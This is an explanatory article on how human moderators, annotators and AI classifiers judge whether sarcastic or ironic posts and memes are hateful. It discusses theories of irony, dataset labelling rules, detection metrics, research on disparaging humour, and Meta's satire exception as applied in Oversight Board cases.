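# Judging harmful intent in sarcastic and ironic content across cultures

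## Irony, sarcasm and how a post gets judged

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts may stay up under the rules of a platform such as Facebook, YouTube or TikTok. Much of it concerns hate speech, which attacks people because of a protected characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or sex. Ironic posts are harder to judge than slurs and open threats because their literal wording differs from their meaning. A post can insult a group in the language of a compliment, or repeat a bigot's words to make fun of the bigot. Human moderators and the AI models that work alongside them have to tell the two apart.

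In an invented example, a photo shows a tour group in red caps with white crosses, running down a platform after a train that has already left. The caption reads "Trust the Swiss to be on time." This is a meme, an image with a short caption, and its meaning usually depends on both. Here the sarcasm is clear only when the two are read together, since the caption by itself is a compliment and the photo just shows people missing a train.

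### What the words mean

Verbal irony conveys an attitude or meaning that differs from the literal one. Sarcasm is verbal irony aimed at a target, usually to mock or criticise. *Sarcastic comments on Reddit and Twitter* (Liebeskind and Bączkowska, 2025) illustrates the difference with a remark about the weather. "What a lovely day", said in the rain, is only ironic, but it becomes sarcastic when aimed at the person who promised sunshine. The Swiss meme is sarcastic if it targets someone, which it probably does.

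Scholars disagree about this distinction. Some treat irony as a kind of sarcasm, some keep the two separate, and some abandon the distinction. A few would count "You sure know a lot" as sarcasm without irony when it is said to a show-off who really does know a lot. In everyday American English, people use "sarcasm" for most of these cases.

Satire ridicules the follies or vices of people and institutions, usually in the hope of shaming them into doing better. Parody imitates a recognisable work, style or person for comic effect. If a passengers' association posted the meme to embarrass a railway about its timetable, that would be satire, and it would also be parody if the meme copied the layout of a tourist-board poster. The label can matter because some platforms make exceptions for satire.

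None of these words determines whether a post is hateful. A sarcastic post is hateful sarcasm if its intended meaning attacks a protected group, and harmless sarcasm if it doesn't, however harsh the wording. The Swiss meme teases people about their nationality, and most people wouldn't object to it. A meme with the same construction could place a caption praising the honesty of a religious minority over a photo of a pickpocket, which would attack the minority without using a slur. This is implicit harm, which a reader has to infer from context.

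### Three accounts of irony

The philosopher Paul Grice treated irony as openly saying the opposite of what one means. For Grice, conversation rests on the assumption that people are trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and suitably informative. When somebody blatantly breaks one of these expectations, listeners look for another meaning that would make the remark sensible. The meme's caption is plainly false of the people in the photo. The poster chose the photo knowing that viewers could see this, so the poster cannot be hoping to fool them. The poster must therefore mean something else, most obviously the caption's negation, that the Swiss are not always on time.

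That gets the direction right but doesn't capture the insult, since "not always on time" is true of every nation. Popa-Wyatt (2014), in *Pretence and Echo*, collects further objections. One is that a question can be ironic but has no opposite, as when a passenger asks an over-careful driver with a full tank whether they should stop for petrol. Grice himself noticed that if someone points at a car with a smashed window and says all its windows are intact, the remark is blatantly false but doesn't come across as ironic. He concluded that irony also needs a critical or hostile attitude. Wilson (2016), in *Relevance Theory*, raises a more technical problem. For Grice, saying something means committing oneself to its truth. An ironist makes no such commitment, so it is hard to see how they break the rule against saying what one believes to be false.

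Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson treat the speaker's attitude as central to irony. They argue that the speaker echoes somebody's thought or remark and tacitly disowns it. Wilson (2006), *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, compares this account with its main rival. The meme echoes the old cliché of Swiss punctuality, and the poster sets it next to the photo so that it looks silly. The target is then the cliché and whoever believes it, who may include Swiss people proud of their punctuality. Unlike Grice's account, this one also predicts that false praise is easier to understand as irony than false blame. An ironist needs something to echo, and positive expectations (people should be punctual, performances should go well) are nearly always available, so false praise works without any earlier remark. False blame such as "Typical Swiss, late again", over a photo of the group waiting ten minutes early,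 would puzzle viewers unless they knew of somebody who complains that the Swiss are late.

Experiments give this some support. In *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) had people read short stories, and readers were more likely to see irony in a closing line when it echoed something earlier. In *Uncovering echoic mechanisms in verbal irony comprehension*, Cao, Zhou and Zhang (2024) used stories in Chinese, such as one in which a character calls a café "so quiet" or "so noisy". Raters found false blame slightly more ironic when it echoed an earlier worry (a mean rating of 5.16 against 4.85), as predicted, but rated false praise about the same with or without an echo. In the reading-time part of the study, an echo sped readers up on false praise and slowed them down on false blame, which fits the prediction less well. Both studies tested irony itself, in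 text about everyday mishaps, without images or hate speech.

Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, proposed instead that the ironist pretends to be an injudicious person talking to an uninitiated audience, and expects the real addressees to see through the act. Here the poster pretends to be a starry-eyed admirer of Switzerland who has added the slogan without looking at the photo, and whose imagined viewers will agree with it. The poster is mocking both the admirer and those viewers. The theory also gives a natural description of how irony misfires, which is that some real viewers turn out to be the audience the poster was only imagining. Popa-Wyatt proposes combining the two later accounts, so that the ironist pretends to hold a silly view and thereby echoes one that somebody holds or might hold.

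For a moderator, theories of irony differ most in whom they treat as the butt of the joke. If the caption simply means its opposite, the target is Swiss travellers, whereas under the echo and pretence theories it is people who believe the cliché. A filter that reads only the caption "Typical Swiss, late again" finds a slight against a nationality, even though the joke is on the grumbler who says such things in earnest. No theory can guarantee that the poster isn't serious, and people also disagree about whether the poster's meaning or the readers' should count.

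### The cues, and the ones a meme lacks

People rarely work out irony from words alone. In speech they also listen to the voice, although there is no universal sarcastic tone. *Spoken in jest, detected in earnest* (Gao, Nayak and Coler, 2025) reviews studies that describe sarcastic English as slower, louder and lower in pitch, and sarcastic Cantonese as slower but quieter and higher. In *Irony*, Giora and Attardo side with researchers who think listeners notice a contrast with the context rather than a fixed melody. Facial cues include winks, raised eyebrows, smiles and a deliberately blank look. In *MuSAG*, Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025) gave people clips from sarcastic German television shows as sound, transcript or silent video. Sound alone was the most useful and silent video the least.

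Knowing the speaker also helps. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that people understand sarcasm more efficiently when they expect it from that person. The preceding conversation helps for much the same reason. Writers make up for the missing tone of voice with exclamation marks, amplifying words such as "truly", or the "/s" that Reddit users put after a sarcastic comment.

A meme has no tone of voice, and the faces in it usually belong to somebody other than the poster. It often circulates without the conversation it came from, and after a few reposts viewers may no longer know who made it. They then cannot tell whether the Swiss meme began with a commuter in Zurich or with a page that regularly complains about foreigners. They have to interpret the clash between image and caption using their own knowledge and assumptions, and somebody who has never heard that the Swiss are punctual just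 sees an odd caption.

In most of the reading experiments that Giora and Attardo describe, readers thought of the familiar, usually literal, sense first and took longer to reach the sarcastic one, even when they had reason to expect sarcasm. Giora and Attardo conclude that written irony often needs a marker, and that without one readers may take it literally, as happened with *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift's mock recommendation that the Irish poor sell their children as food.

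### From report to appeal

Suppose someone posts the Swiss meme on a large platform. Procedures vary, but review typically starts when a viewer reports the post or an automatic system flags it. A classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, scores how likely the post is to be hate speech. A text-only classifier receives only the compliment. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text, at least receives both parts of the joke.

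The platform sets a high and a low threshold for the score. The system may automatically remove a post that scores above the high threshold, leaves up a post that scores below the low one, and sends anything in between to a human reviewer. The reviewer has the post, the written rules and perhaps some information about the account, and must decide whether the meme attacks people for their nationality. Possible outcomes include leaving the post up, removing it, adding a warning or limiting its spread. If the post is removed, the poster can usually appeal to another reviewer and, on some platforms, eventually to an outside body. An appeal is often the first chance anyone has to explain who posted the meme and what they were trying to say.

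### Labels and scores

The classifier learned what counts as hate speech from labelled examples. The usual way to label them is to write guidelines, show each item to several annotators (people paid or asked to label content for a dataset) and keep the majority answer. Scott and colleagues had three annotators judge whether each of 214 clips was sarcastic. The annotators all agreed on 155 clips and split two to one on the other 59, but a majority label doesn't show that difference. If two annotators judge the Swiss meme harmless and a third calls it an attack, the dataset records "harmless", and a model trained on the final labels gets no information about the disagreement.

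A cheaper method is to use authors' own hashtags as labels, which gives researchers millions of examples, but the labels are noisy. Liebeskind and Bączkowska cite a check in which an expert agreed with fewer than 15% of the sarcasm hashtags and about 28% of the irony hashtags on a set of tweets.

Researchers then score a model by comparing its verdicts with the labels. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, gave 406 clips of Chinese stand-up comedy to Qwen2.5-Omni, a small model that takes text, sound and video. The model is far behind current ones and was tested for sarcasm, not hate, but the counts illustrate how the measures work. In moderation, the label "hateful" would replace "sarcastic".

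| Label and verdict | Transcript only | Transcript and sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, model flagged it | 115 | 149 |
| Sarcastic, model missed it | 72 | 38 |
| Not sarcastic, model flagged it | 97 | 140 |
| Not sarcastic, model passed it | 122 | 79 |

In the transcript column, precision is the share of flagged items that were sarcastic, 115 out of 212, or 54%. Recall is the share of sarcastic items that the model flagged, 115 out of 187, or 61%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-sarcastic items that it flagged, 97 out of 219, or 44%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), which is low if either of them is low. Here it is 57.6%. Because F1 ignores the 122 non-sarcastic items that the model correctly left unflagged, researchers often prefer macro-F1, which averages the F1 for detecting sarcastic items with the F1 for detecting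 non-sarcastic ones. The second score is 59.1%, so macro-F1 is 58.4%.

Adding sound raises recall to 80% and F1 to 62.6%, but it also raises the false-positive rate to 64% and lowers macro-F1 to 54.8%. Whether sound helped therefore depends on the measure, and on whether missed sarcasm matters more than false alarms.

Precision also depends on how common the target is. Nearly half of these clips were sarcastic, whereas hateful posts are a small part of ordinary traffic. If one post in a hundred were hateful, a classifier with the transcript column's recall and false-positive rate would flag about 61 posts correctly and 4,385 wrongly out of every 10,000. Its precision would fall from 54% to under 2%.

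Krippendorff's alpha measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. One can also calculate it from the table by treating the model and the dataset label as two annotators. They disagree on 169 of 406 clips, or 41.6%. Two verdicts drawn at random from the combined 812 (399 "sarcastic", 413 "not sarcastic") would differ 50.0% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.416/0.500, or about 0.17.

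Human annotators do better than that. Scott and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, a close relative of alpha, of 0.623 for a set of clips on which pairs of annotators agreed about 82% of the time. Annotators still split two to one on 59 clips, and a model that gives the minority answer on one of these is marked wrong.

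## Whether the intent, the meaning or the effect of a joke is judged

Defining hateful sarcasm by its intended meaning doesn't settle who gets to say what that meaning was. People who disagree about a joke are often judging different things. There are four candidates:

- The author's private intent is what the author wanted to say or bring about. Nobody else can observe it directly.
- The reconstructed meaning is what a competent reader would take the author to be saying, given the post and any context that comes with it. A competent reader knows the language, the conventions of memes and the stereotypes involved.
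- The audience's reading is what the people who saw the post took it to mean, which may vary from one viewer to the next.
- The effect on the target group is what happens to its members because of the post, either because they saw it or because other people treat them differently afterwards.

Whether a moderator judges a post by its intent, meaning or effect, the post can be hateful or not and sarcastic or not, which gives four combinations. The invented examples below are about Methodists, because few people have strong feelings about them.

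| | Not sarcastic | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | "The Methodists are having a jumble sale on Saturday." | "Another Methodist jumble sale. Will the violence never end?" |
| Hateful | "Methodists are thieves. Don't rent to them." | "Do rent to Methodists. Nobody needs that many spoons." |

*SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) collects 479 real entries from the Turkish discussion site Ekşi Sözlük. Of these, 94 are both hateful and sarcastic, 154 are only hateful, 107 are only sarcastic and 124 are neither. The counts don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers looked for discussions likely to attract hostility. In one of the entries that are only sarcastic, a user answers the question of whether the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world by saying that minibus and taxi drivers do.

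The spoons post belongs in the hateful row if its author is telling people that Methodists steal. But she could be a Methodist herself, and a landlord may have just refused her a flat because, he claims, Methodists steal. If she posts the line over a photo of an empty cutlery drawer to make fun of him, her private intent is harmless. The post doesn't mention the landlord, though, so a competent reader who has only the post will take it to claim that Methodists steal, which is hateful. The audience's reading is mostly harmless, because most of the people who see the post are friends who know the story and laugh at the landlord. Then somebody shares a screenshot with the local Methodist church, and the effect is harmful because two members who were looking for flats give up, expecting landlords to turn them away.

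If she had included the landlord's message in the picture, a competent reader would have seen that he was the target. The meaning a reader reconstructs therefore depends on how much context they have. A moderator who sees only the post and one who also sees the conversation around it can both reason well and still reach opposite verdicts.

### "It was only a joke"

People whose posts get them into trouble often say that they were only joking. As a defence against a charge of hatefulness, this needs three premises:

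1. The author was joking.
2. People who are joking don't mean what they say.
3. A post is hateful only if its author means something hateful.

If all three are true, the post wasn't hateful. Each of them has a problem.

An author who claims to have been joking is often telling the truth, but may also have meant the joke as an attack. Someone can want both to get a laugh and to run down Methodists, for example. In-Mind's *It's just a joke, right?*, a review of research on sexist humour, describes disparaging jokes as a socially acceptable outlet for prejudice that also lets people avoid accountability for their beliefs.

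The claim that jokers don't mean what they say is true only of the literal words. Nobody reads the spoons post as a real recommendation of Methodist tenants, but the accusation of theft remains, and that was the point of the post. The literal words are usually the polite part of hateful sarcasm, so a joker who disowns only those words hasn't disowned the insult.

This premise fits some other jokes better. A pun may make no claim about anybody. A joke may also require the teller and the listener to know a stereotype without requiring either to believe it, so not every joke that uses a stereotype asserts that it is true. Whoever judges the joke has to work out whether it still conveys something about the group once the literal wording is set aside.

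Under the last premise, only private intent counts. One objection is that people are also responsible for carelessness. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at a phone didn't mean to, but the cyclist still has a complaint. A defender can reply that carelessness differs from hatred and deserves a lighter penalty. That seems right as a judgment of the author, but a moderator also has to decide what to do about the post. The Methodist tenant doesn't deserve a suspension for mocking her landlord, but it may still be reasonable to ask her to repost the joke with his message attached.

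The defence that a remark was a joke is strongest when a reader can find out that the joke targets something other than the group it mentions, or makes no claim about that group. Without such evidence, the moderator has to rely on the author's account of what the joke meant.

### Poe's law and deniability

In 2005, during an online argument about creationism, Nathan Poe wrote that without a smiley or another obvious sign of humour, someone will always mistake a parody of creationism for the real thing. This became known as Poe's law, and people now apply it to extreme views in general. It is an adage rather than a research finding, but we can say fairly exactly when it should hold.

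A reader who wonders whether a post is sincere has some expectation before reading it, which depends on where it appeared and who wrote it. The wording then shifts that expectation. In terms of odds:

odds of sincerity after reading = odds before reading × (chance that a sincere author would write this ÷ chance that a parodist would write this)

Readers normally recognise parody by its exaggeration. If sincere believers already write things as extreme as a parodist would, the wording is about equally likely to come from either and doesn't help the reader tell them apart. The odds that a post is sincere then stay at nine to one on a forum where nine in ten such posts are sincere, and at one to nine on a satire page where one in ten is. The reader has to rely on the source and the setting, and a screenshot can remove both.

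Poe's law is usually about satirists whom readers mistakenly take seriously, but someone who is serious can exploit the same ambiguity on purpose. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on indirect speech, cites an argument by Steven Pinker and colleagues that people speak indirectly to keep deniability. Their standard example is a driver who hints to a police officer that they might settle a fine on the spot. A corrupt officer will take the hint, while an honest one will find the remark too vague to prosecute, so the driver risks much less than by offering a bribe outright.

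Hateful sarcasm can work the same way. Readers who share the prejudice understand the spoons post and enjoy it, and if a moderator objects, the author says it was a silly joke about cutlery. This is a good reply to someone who has to prove private intent, but a weaker one to a moderator judging the reconstructed meaning, who can ask what else would explain the post. The tenant has an answer, since the landlord's message explains both the caption and the empty drawer. An author who can't say what the joke was, other than that Methodists steal, has denied the obvious reading without offering another.

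### How often readers miss what the author meant

Poe's law predicts that misreadings will happen, but measuring how often they do requires asking writers what they meant. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users, nearly all of them in Britain or the United States, for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. Users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and write a version that said the same thing plainly. A linguist then checked the explanations. After all the quality checks, 777 of 1,236 sarcastic tweets remained, along with 3,707 non-sarcastic ones.

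The researchers also had three other people label each tweet in a tenth of the dataset without hearing from its author, and took the majority answer. They picked annotators of the same gender from the same country to limit disagreement about what "sarcasm" covers.

| | Annotators saw sarcasm | Annotators saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not mean sarcasm | 50 | 322 |

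The annotators missed 26 (30%) of the 87 tweets that were meant sarcastically. Of the 111 tweets they called sarcastic, 50 (45%) weren't meant that way. They matched the author on 83% of the tweets overall, but that figure overstates how well they detected sarcasm, because most of the tweets weren't sarcastic and the annotators usually labelled those correctly. They also agreed only modestly with one another. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair.

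In one of the tweets, for example, somebody thanks an author for being so entertaining at a book signing. The person who wrote it explained that the author had berated them for supposedly lying about a flight to Singapore straight after the event. A reader who doesn't know this would take the thanks as sincere.

In *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (2022), Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues repeated the comparison with five native speakers per text, using 1,400 English and 1,400 Arabic texts labelled by their own writers. Individual readers reached an F1 of about 0.52 in both languages, while majority votes reached 0.61 in English and 0.67 in Arabic. The writer of one text, "Biden is a great President like none other we have had", meant it sarcastically, but both the majority of readers and the best detection system classified it as sincere.

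In the same study's second task, readers saw a sarcastic text next to its author's plain version and had to pick the sarcastic one. The majority was right 97% of the time in English and 93.5% in Arabic. People can evidently recognise sarcasm when they know it is there and have something to compare it with. They are much worse at deciding whether a single text is sarcastic, which is what a moderator has to do.

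Software did even worse at first. Detectors that had reached an F1 of up to 0.874 on older datasets scored no higher than 0.364 on Oprea and Magdy's tweets. By 2022, however, the best English system in Abu Farha and colleagues' comparison scored 0.605 on similar data, about the same as the human majority.

Both studies tested sarcasm in text that could be understood without images and had no hate speech labels, so they don't show how often people misjudge hateful sarcasm. However, they show that a writer who says "I was being sarcastic" may well be telling the truth even if three reasonable readers saw no sarcasm. The writers in these studies had little reason to lie, whereas someone appealing against a removal has a good reason to claim falsely that they were joking. Writers' own labels are therefore better evidence of intent in a survey than in an appeal.

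### What disparaging jokes do to an audience

An author's good intentions would matter less if jokes about a group reliably made people treat it worse. Ford and Ferguson (2004), in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*, proposed how this could happen in their prejudiced norm theory. Prejudiced people often hold back because they expect others to disapprove. Someone who tells a disparaging joke invites listeners to treat its content as unserious. Listeners who go along with it conclude that people in this setting tolerate such remarks, and those who are prejudiced adjust their behaviour to the looser norm. If a listener refuses to treat the remark as a joke, the process stops. The theory predicts that disparaging jokes make prejudiced people more tolerant of discrimination. It doesn't require the jokes to make anyone else prejudiced.

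*Effects of exposure to sexist humor on perceptions of normative tolerance* (Ford, Wentzel and Lorion, 2001) found that sexist jokes led men high in hostile sexism, meaning open antagonism towards women, to see sexism as more acceptable in the setting they were in. In a 2008 experiment by Ford's group, sexist humour made men with such attitudes less willing to donate to a women's organisation.

A joke's effect also depends on its target. *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men* (McLatchie and Thomae, 2023) summarizes research in which jokes released prejudice against groups about whom society has mixed feelings, such as Muslims and gay men, but not against terrorists or politicians, whom people already feel free to dislike.

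McLatchie and Thomae twice failed to reproduce earlier findings that reading sexist jokes raised some men's self-reported willingness to commit rape in hypothetical scenarios. One of the earlier studies, which Thomae co-wrote, had found this effect only among men high in hostile sexism. The two researchers repeated that study twice, with 530 men in total, after publicly registering their plans. Participants read either four sexist jokes and one neutral joke, or four neutral jokes and one sexist joke. The second attempt used newer jokes, in case the old ones had dated. In both attempts, the estimated effect for men high in hostile sexism was slightly in the opposite direction. Combined with the original study, the data were about 25 times as likely if there was no effect as they were under the original hypothesis.

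This removes a dramatic claim about what sexist jokes do and weakens the support for the theory, since researchers had counted the finding as evidence. It doesn't directly test whether jokes change perceived norms or donations.

*Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat* (Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, also preregistered, in which 384 people watched either a sexist clip or an equally offensive but non-sexist one by the American comedian Anthony Jeselnik. Each clip lasted a little over a minute. The sexist clip had no substantial effect on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are weak and need protecting. This is a fairly weak test of the theory, because the theory applies only when the audience goes along with the joke, and viewers in a pilot study rated both clips only about 2.2 out of 5 for funniness.

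Weber and colleagues did find a small drop in women's interest in taking a leadership role. This effect on the target group doesn't depend on anyone else becoming more prejudiced. *Just a joke?* reports four experiments on another such effect, in which women took parts of an intelligence test after watching sexist or non-sexist comedy. Women who had watched sexist comedy scored lower in two of the experiments, and results in the other two were mixed. With all four pooled, they scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

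All these experiments tested disparaging humour in written jokes or comedy, and none tested irony or memes separately. They give some reason to think that such humour can do harm, though the effects are mostly small and some do not hold up. Because the effects are averages over many people, a moderator cannot use them to tell what one meme did to one group of viewers. Measuring that directly would take an experiment.

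### Why judging by effect is hard on satire

Satire of bigotry has to repeat the bigot's opinion in order to mock it. This will hurt some members of the target group, and some bigots will enjoy it because they take it at face value. If posts are judged by their effect, both reactions count against the post, whatever its point was. The rule then penalizes people who are attacking bigotry, and who may well belong to the targeted group themselves, as the Methodist tenant does.

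Judging a joke by its effect would also let careless or hostile readers decide whether a post is harmful. The person who answered that taxi drivers rule the world can't stop someone from sharing the exchange with the answer cropped out, and Swift couldn't stop readers from taking *A Modest Proposal* literally. An author can avoid this risk only by writing nothing that anyone could misread, which rules out most satire. A group that wanted to get rid of a satirist could do so by reporting that it was hurt.

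A supporter of judging by effect can answer that good effects should count too. Satire may embarrass bigots and comfort the people they attack. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that viewers could take even Jeselnik's jokes as exposing how ugly the stereotypes are. This answer is fair in principle, but nobody knows how to weigh the good effects of a single post against the bad ones. Another answer is to count only the effects of reasonable readings. Moderators would then have to decide which readings are reasonable, which is most of what they already do when they judge the reconstructed meaning.

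The concern about effects still has some force. If hateful jokes never hurt anybody, there would be little reason to have rules about them, and the tenant's good intentions are no help to the two people who stopped looking for a flat. Evidence about effects seems more useful for deciding what the rules should forbid than for deciding whether a particular post breaks them. It can also justify a mild response, such as adding context, where the post's meaning wouldn't justify removing it. (Platforms have their own tests for satire.)

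### Three labelling rules and one joke

Researchers who build datasets also have to choose whether to label a joke's intent, meaning or effect, and that choice determines what a model is trained or tested to detect.

Metin and Keküllüoğlu told their annotators to work out what a sarcastic entry meant before deciding whether it was hateful. Mock praise that conveys contempt for a group counts as hateful, but sarcasm whose underlying claim contains no hostility towards a group does not. The instructions refer to intended meaning, but the annotators never heard from the entries' writers, so the labels record the meaning they reconstructed. The annotators labelled sarcasm separately from hate speech in this text dataset, which makes the four-way count possible. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.755 for hate speech and 0.659 for sarcasm before the annotators met to discuss their disagreements.

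In *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), annotators first labelled 5,000 Arabic memes as hateful or not hateful. They then labelled the hateful memes with one or more types of attack, such as "Mocking", "Slurs" or "Dehumanization", and the rest as "Humor", "Sarcasm" or "Other". "Sarcasm" therefore applies only to memes already judged not hateful, and the guidelines define it as irony about general behaviour or institutions rather than a protected group.

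The scheme can still record a sarcastic attack as hateful, probably under "Mocking", which has 1,007 memes. But the labels don't show which of those memes are sarcastic, so researchers can't use them to measure how much hateful sarcasm a model misses. A model trained on the detailed labels could also learn to treat sarcasm as a sign of harmlessness, since all 1,393 memes labelled sarcastic are harmless.

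Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, labelled jokes in English and Arabic text, images and videos. They studied harmful humour, which is broader than hate speech and doesn't have to be ironic. They give two inconsistent definitions of "harmful". In one passage, a joke is harmful if it uses a sensitive theme to demean or target any person. In the annotation guideline, a joke is harmful if it includes sexual, violent, racial, religious or similar themes that could cause discomfort, and safe only if it is strictly free of them. The first definition depends mainly on what the joke does with its theme, whereas under the second the theme alone is enough to make the joke harmful.

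The label for the spoons meme depends heavily on these choices. The table compares the labels it would get from annotators who think it means that Methodists steal and from annotators who know about the landlord.

| Rule | Taken to mean that Methodists steal | Taken to mock the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Metin and Keküllüoğlu | Hateful and sarcastic | Not hateful, sarcastic |
| Kmainasi and colleagues | Hateful, type "Mocking" | Not hateful, type "Sarcasm" |
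| Sharshar and colleagues, demeaning someone | Harmful | Safe, unless the landlord counts as the person demeaned |
| Sharshar and colleagues, sensitive theme | Harmful | Harmful, if a joke about religion could cause discomfort |

Only Metin and Keküllüoğlu's rule records the sarcasm however the annotators read the post. The rule about sensitive themes treats the tenant the same as somebody who really thinks that Methodists steal. Even under the narrower definition in *Harm or Humor*, her post could count as harmful, because "any person" includes bigots.

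The annotations in *Harm or Humor* suggest that the annotators often applied the broader definition. They marked a pun about a penis having its ups and downs as harmful on the grounds that sexual innuendo is unsuitable for a general audience, though the joke demeans nobody. They also marked a joke about crossing human and goat DNA and getting thrown out of the zoo as harmful, because it hints at bestiality.

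The annotators had an agreement alpha of 0.88 for text, higher than Metin and Keküllüoğlu's annotators had for either label. The datasets differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that it is easier to agree on whether a joke mentions sex than on what a sarcastic remark implies. High agreement shows that annotators applied a rule consistently, but a consistently applied rule can still misclassify harmless jokes.

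A model can then be marked wrong for applying the other definition. Sharshar and colleagues counted it as an error when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised the innuendo in the penis pun but passed the joke because it didn't target or demean any group.

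## How platform rules and human reviewers treat satire

Platforms also have to define satire, and their reviewers have to apply that definition to posts by strangers. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is a well-documented example, partly because the Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals from users, publishes detailed rulings on Meta's decisions. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations, but it may reject them.

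### What the rules allow

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy prohibits direct attacks on people because of a protected characteristic and sorts them into two tiers of severity. Calling an ethnic group terrorists falls in the more serious tier, and calling it dishonest falls in the less serious one. The policy mainly protects people rather than ideas or institutions, so it restricts jokes about Methodists more than jokes about Methodism.

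Meta makes a narrow exception for satire. A post that would otherwise break the rules may stay up only if it satirises its offending elements, or attributes them to someone else to mock or criticise them. This is close to the echo theory of irony. The exception depends on the post's target, so it isn't enough that the author was joking. The tenant's post about spoons would probably qualify if it included the landlord's message, and probably not without it.

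Facebook used to have a broader exception for humour, but dropped it after a civil rights audit that ended in July 2020. The company told the Board that it couldn't define "what is perceived to be funny" in a way that worked at scale.

Another exception covers people who repeat hateful speech to condemn or report it, and people who use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way. Meta allows this when the speaker's intention is clear and may remove the post when it isn't. In practice, posters have to make their intention clear in the post itself, so Meta can still remove a post that is probably harmless.

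YouTube's hate speech policy has long made exceptions for material with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose. Its harassment policy has separately exempted insults in scripted satire, stand-up comedy and music, though YouTube warns that people can't harass someone and then claim to have been joking. This exemption for insults depends on a recognisable kind of performance, whereas Meta's depends on who the target is. A stand-up comedian would therefore seem to have an easier case under YouTube's approach than someone who posts a stock photo with a caption.

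### The "Two Buttons" case

Meta kept its satire exception private until a dispute over one meme, described in the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* decision (2021). On 24 December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States commented on a public page that discusses religion from a secular perspective. The comment contained a thinking-face emoji followed by a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating character faces two red buttons. The user had put a Turkish flag over the character's face. The buttons were labelled "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it".

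A user in Sri Lanka reported the comment as hate speech. Two moderators reviewed it within a short time. One thought it was hate speech, and the other thought it broke the Cruel and Insensitive policy, which covers mocking victims. Facebook removed the comment under the Cruel and Insensitive policy and told the commenter so. On appeal, it upheld the removal but decided that the hate speech policy was the right basis, without telling the commenter.

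Facebook had judged the two buttons separately. It regarded the claim that the genocide was a lie as a negative generalisation, but not a direct attack on Armenians. The claim that Armenians were terrorists did break the rules, because it accused people of being criminals based on their ethnicity. Facebook concluded that the exception for users who repeat such statements to condemn them didn't apply, because a reader could reasonably see the sweating character as either condemning or embracing the statements.

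A majority of the Board overturned the removal after reading the meme as a whole. People usually use this cartoon to point out that two positions conflict, as denying a massacre conflicts with saying its victims deserved it. Because a Turkish flag covered the face, the majority took the target to be a government that both denies the genocide and justifies it. The emoji, which people often use sarcastically, supported that reading. In the majority's view, Facebook had, in the name of protecting Armenians, removed a post that took their side. The majority also thought satire would lose some of its effect if authors had to declare their intentions.

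The minority agreed that satire deserves protection but thought the user might have been endorsing the statements. They added that the user couldn't properly explain the joke. In the appeal, the user said that the comment pointed out "the irony of a particular historical event" and that humour is subjective, which doesn't identify a target. The minority accepted that satire can be ambiguous, but thought it should be clear whether it attacks the Turkish government or the Armenians. They also worried that the words would damage the self-respect of people whose ancestors suffered genocide, and could increase the risk of violence.

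The majority and the minority both wanted the author's meaning to be clear, but they disagreed about how much background knowledge to expect of readers. The majority assumed readers would know how people use the cartoon and what the Turkish government says about 1915. The minority wanted the post itself to give more specific context.

The majority's reading is more convincing. A critic has an obvious reason to show Turkey sweating over two incompatible excuses, but a sincere denier has little reason to do so. The user's vague explanation counts against the satirical reading, but the meme's meaning is clearer than the explanation.

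The Board made five recommendations. Meta (2023) lists the replies it gave in June 2021:

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Tell users which rule the company enforced, and let them appeal again if it changes | Agreed that accurate notices matter, and would assess how to provide them |
| Publish the satire exception | Would add it to the public rules by the end of the year |
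| Give moderators time and access to local teams when they assess satire | Would give regional and specialist teams a new framework for satire, and assess whether to extend it |
| Let users state in an appeal that an exception applies | Would explore this |
| Give such appeals priority for human review | Needed time to assess this |

The public rules now include the satire exception. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) links the case to later work on letting users explain themselves when they appeal.

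Meta only partly followed the recommendation about moderators. The company said it couldn't immediately extend the new assessment to ordinary moderators because satire depends so much on context. Sending more posts to specialists might also slow reviews and divert attention from more severe violations. These concerns are legitimate, but Meta's decision meant that the first person to review a satirical meme might be unable to apply the exception meant for it. Meta's current policy still lists satire among the matters that need extra information or context.

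While developing the framework, Meta consulted comedians, academics, journalists and others, who said that true satire doesn't "punch down", or pick on people with less power. This test is less useful than it sounds because a reviewer has to identify the target first. The two-buttons meme punches up if its target is the Turkish government, but down if its target is the Armenians.

### When a joke is no excuse

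In 2023 the Oversight Board considered a Facebook post from Iraq with a photo of a badly bruised woman. According to the Arabic caption, she had written to her husband asking for a veil, but a spelling mistake turned it into a request for a donkey, and he beat her. The caption added that she got what she deserved, with laughing emojis throughout. The Board found that the post broke Meta's rules on bullying and harassment because it mocked the woman's injuries.

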